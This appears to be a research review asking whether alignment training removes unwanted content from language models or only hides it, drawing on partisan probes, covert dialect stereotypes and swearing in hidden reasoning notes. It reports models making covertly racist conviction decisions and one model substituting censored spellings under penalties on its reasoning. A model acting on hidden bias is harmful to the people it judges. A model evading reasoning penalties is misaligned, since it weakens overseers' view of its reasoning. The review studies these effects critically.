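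The experiment could not have found substitutes, because "null" was the only answer the models learned to give to unsafe inputs. Jain and colleagues found a similar separation between safe and unsafe instructions in Llama-2 and Llama-3. But they compared base models with finished chat models, so other parts of fine-tuning may have contributed to the separation.

### A partisan direction with a narrower spread

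Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for political leanings inside Llama 3.1 8B before and after alignment. Tam used a probe from earlier work on the aligned version, Instruct, built with 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given one tweet from each party, the probe would score the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time. Tam gave both versions 84 prompts, most of them political, and used the probe to score each version's internal activity.

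| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.500 | 1.253 | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| Instruct | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.169 | 0.070 |

The standard deviation of the scores fell by 70% after alignment. This is a better measure than the change in range, because one extreme prompt, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, greatly widened the base model's range. The text also changed. The base model predicted that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people", while Instruct described the proposal neutrally.

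The Instruct model's average of 0.169 is on the Republican side of the scale, but its answers didn't lean Republican. Tam traced most of that average to a constant that comes from the tweets, and much of the rest to a feature for formal, numbered text. A probe can therefore pick up style as well as politics.

Tam concludes that alignment left the partisan structure intact and cut its connection to the output. The study shows that the aligned model, Instruct, can still distinguish partisan texts, but not that the structure is unchanged. Tam warns that the base model's scores can't be read as partisan because the probe was trained on Instruct. Checking whether the structure changed would require a second probe trained on the base model. If Instruct received a chat template, that could also explain part of the narrower spread in its scores, because the last tokens before each reply would be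 identical.

To look for more specific content, Tam split the internal activity into 32,768 features and identified five that responded to recognisable political messages, such as attacks on Joe Biden. None of the five was active in Instruct on any prompt, but they were seldom active in the base model either, and one also responded to prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

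Better evidence comes from artificially strengthening two of these features, which made the base model's political answers partisan but left Instruct's balanced. Alignment therefore seems to have weakened the link between these features and what the model writes. The earlier work found that the partisan direction as a whole could still affect Instruct's answers, so Tam's description of the link as "severed" is too strong for that direction.

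### Stereotypes that appear only indirectly

Content can influence a model's answers without appearing in them. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing models' overt stereotypes about African Americans, measured when a prompt names the group, with their covert stereotypes, measured when a prompt only quotes someone using African American English.

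For the covert test, they put a tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. They then did the same with a tweet in standard American English. In one version of the test, the second tweet was a translation of the first, so that only the dialect differed. A trait's score for such pairs is

score = average of log [ P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | standard English) ]

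A positive score means that the model associates the trait more with speakers of African American English.

To see what human feedback changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The table shows how favorable the most strongly associated adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Stereotypes | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | p-value |
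|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 0.221 | 1.047 | below 0.001 |
| Covert | −1.146 | −1.029 | 0.6 |

The gap between overt and covert stereotypes grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1, entirely because the overt ones became more positive. The covert ones also became slightly more positive, though that change could easily be chance. A separate measure of covert stereotype strength rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but that wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.3). The paper's discussion states that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, which goes further than these tests support.

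The covert stereotypes affected decisions. The researchers told models that someone was accused of a crime and gave them only a text written by the defendant. Overall, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% of the time when it was in standard English. The difference also appeared in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so training with human feedback had not stopped the prejudice from influencing their outputs.

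GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Aligning to What?* by testing the same models before and after training them. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and two other preference methods, and Mistral 7B with DPO, mostly on data meant to make models helpful and harmless. The next table shows the average and standard deviation, across all personality traits, of the change in score after DPO.

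| Model | Covert, same meaning | Covert, different meanings | Overt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.175 ± 0.031 | −0.026 ± 0.201 | −0.365 ± 0.232 |
| Llama 3, with SFT first | 0.053 ± 0.005 | 0.044 ± 0.005 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |
| Mistral | 0.044 ± 0.003 | −0.028 ± 0.007 | −0.116 ± 0.029 |

The standard deviations matter more than the averages here because if every trait's score rises by the same amount, the model still associates the same traits most strongly with each dialect. This is roughly what happened in Llama 3 when the texts had the same meaning. The overt scores changed much more unevenly, so some traits rose relative to others.

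Barnhart and colleagues conclude that preference training leaves covert bias largely unchanged and that overt bias is easier to alter. The table supports this best for texts with the same meaning. When the texts differed in content, Llama 3's covert scores changed almost as unevenly as its overt ones, and neither changed much when SFT came before preference training. They also trained only a small set of added weights, so training all the weights might have had a larger effect.

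They also tested Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had been through far more training. Its covert scores varied less from trait to trait, but nearly all were negative, which the researchers interpret as a new bias. The negative scores mean that the model was less likely to use these adjectives after African American English than after standard English. The probability must have gone to other words, but the scores don't show which ones.

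Both studies fit a simpler explanation than displacement, which is that training reduces the stereotypes its examples cover and leaves the others unchanged. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. To show displacement, researchers would have to find that covert bias rises as overt bias falls in the same training run, and that covert bias rises less when they leave out the examples about overt bias.

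### Swearing in working notes

Many newer models write working notes before they answer, which users seldom see. If training penalised swearing only in answers, the swearing might move into the notes. *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (November 2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, might seem to show this. It covers 200,353 attempts at tasks by 102 models. Fourteen of the models swore, mostly in their notes when they were stuck. Excluding one model that the company had studied separately, the word "f-ck" appeared in 33 graded attempts, but never in a message.

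The report doesn't compare any model before and after safety training, so it can't show that such training moved swearing from messages into notes. Its results for older models are evidence against this. The 44 models released before mid-July 2026 never swore in their notes or messages in 60,949 attempts. Most of them had presumably been through safety training too, so if that training generally pushed swearing into the notes, some of them should have sworn there. About half had written too little for the absence of swearing to mean much, but the other 21 never swore in 38,080 attempts.

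According to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026), the report's author doesn't fully understand why newer models swear more. He suspects that developers now train them on harder tasks, where the models get stuck more often and fall back on the frustrated language in their pretraining text.

The notes do contain one substitute. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes an attempt in which the model of that name wrote "f\*ck" 787 times and the full word only five times. A penalty on the exact spelling could produce this. Skaf and colleagues found something similar when they penalised particular strings in a model's reasoning. But people also censor the word this way, so the model could have learned the spelling from pretraining text.
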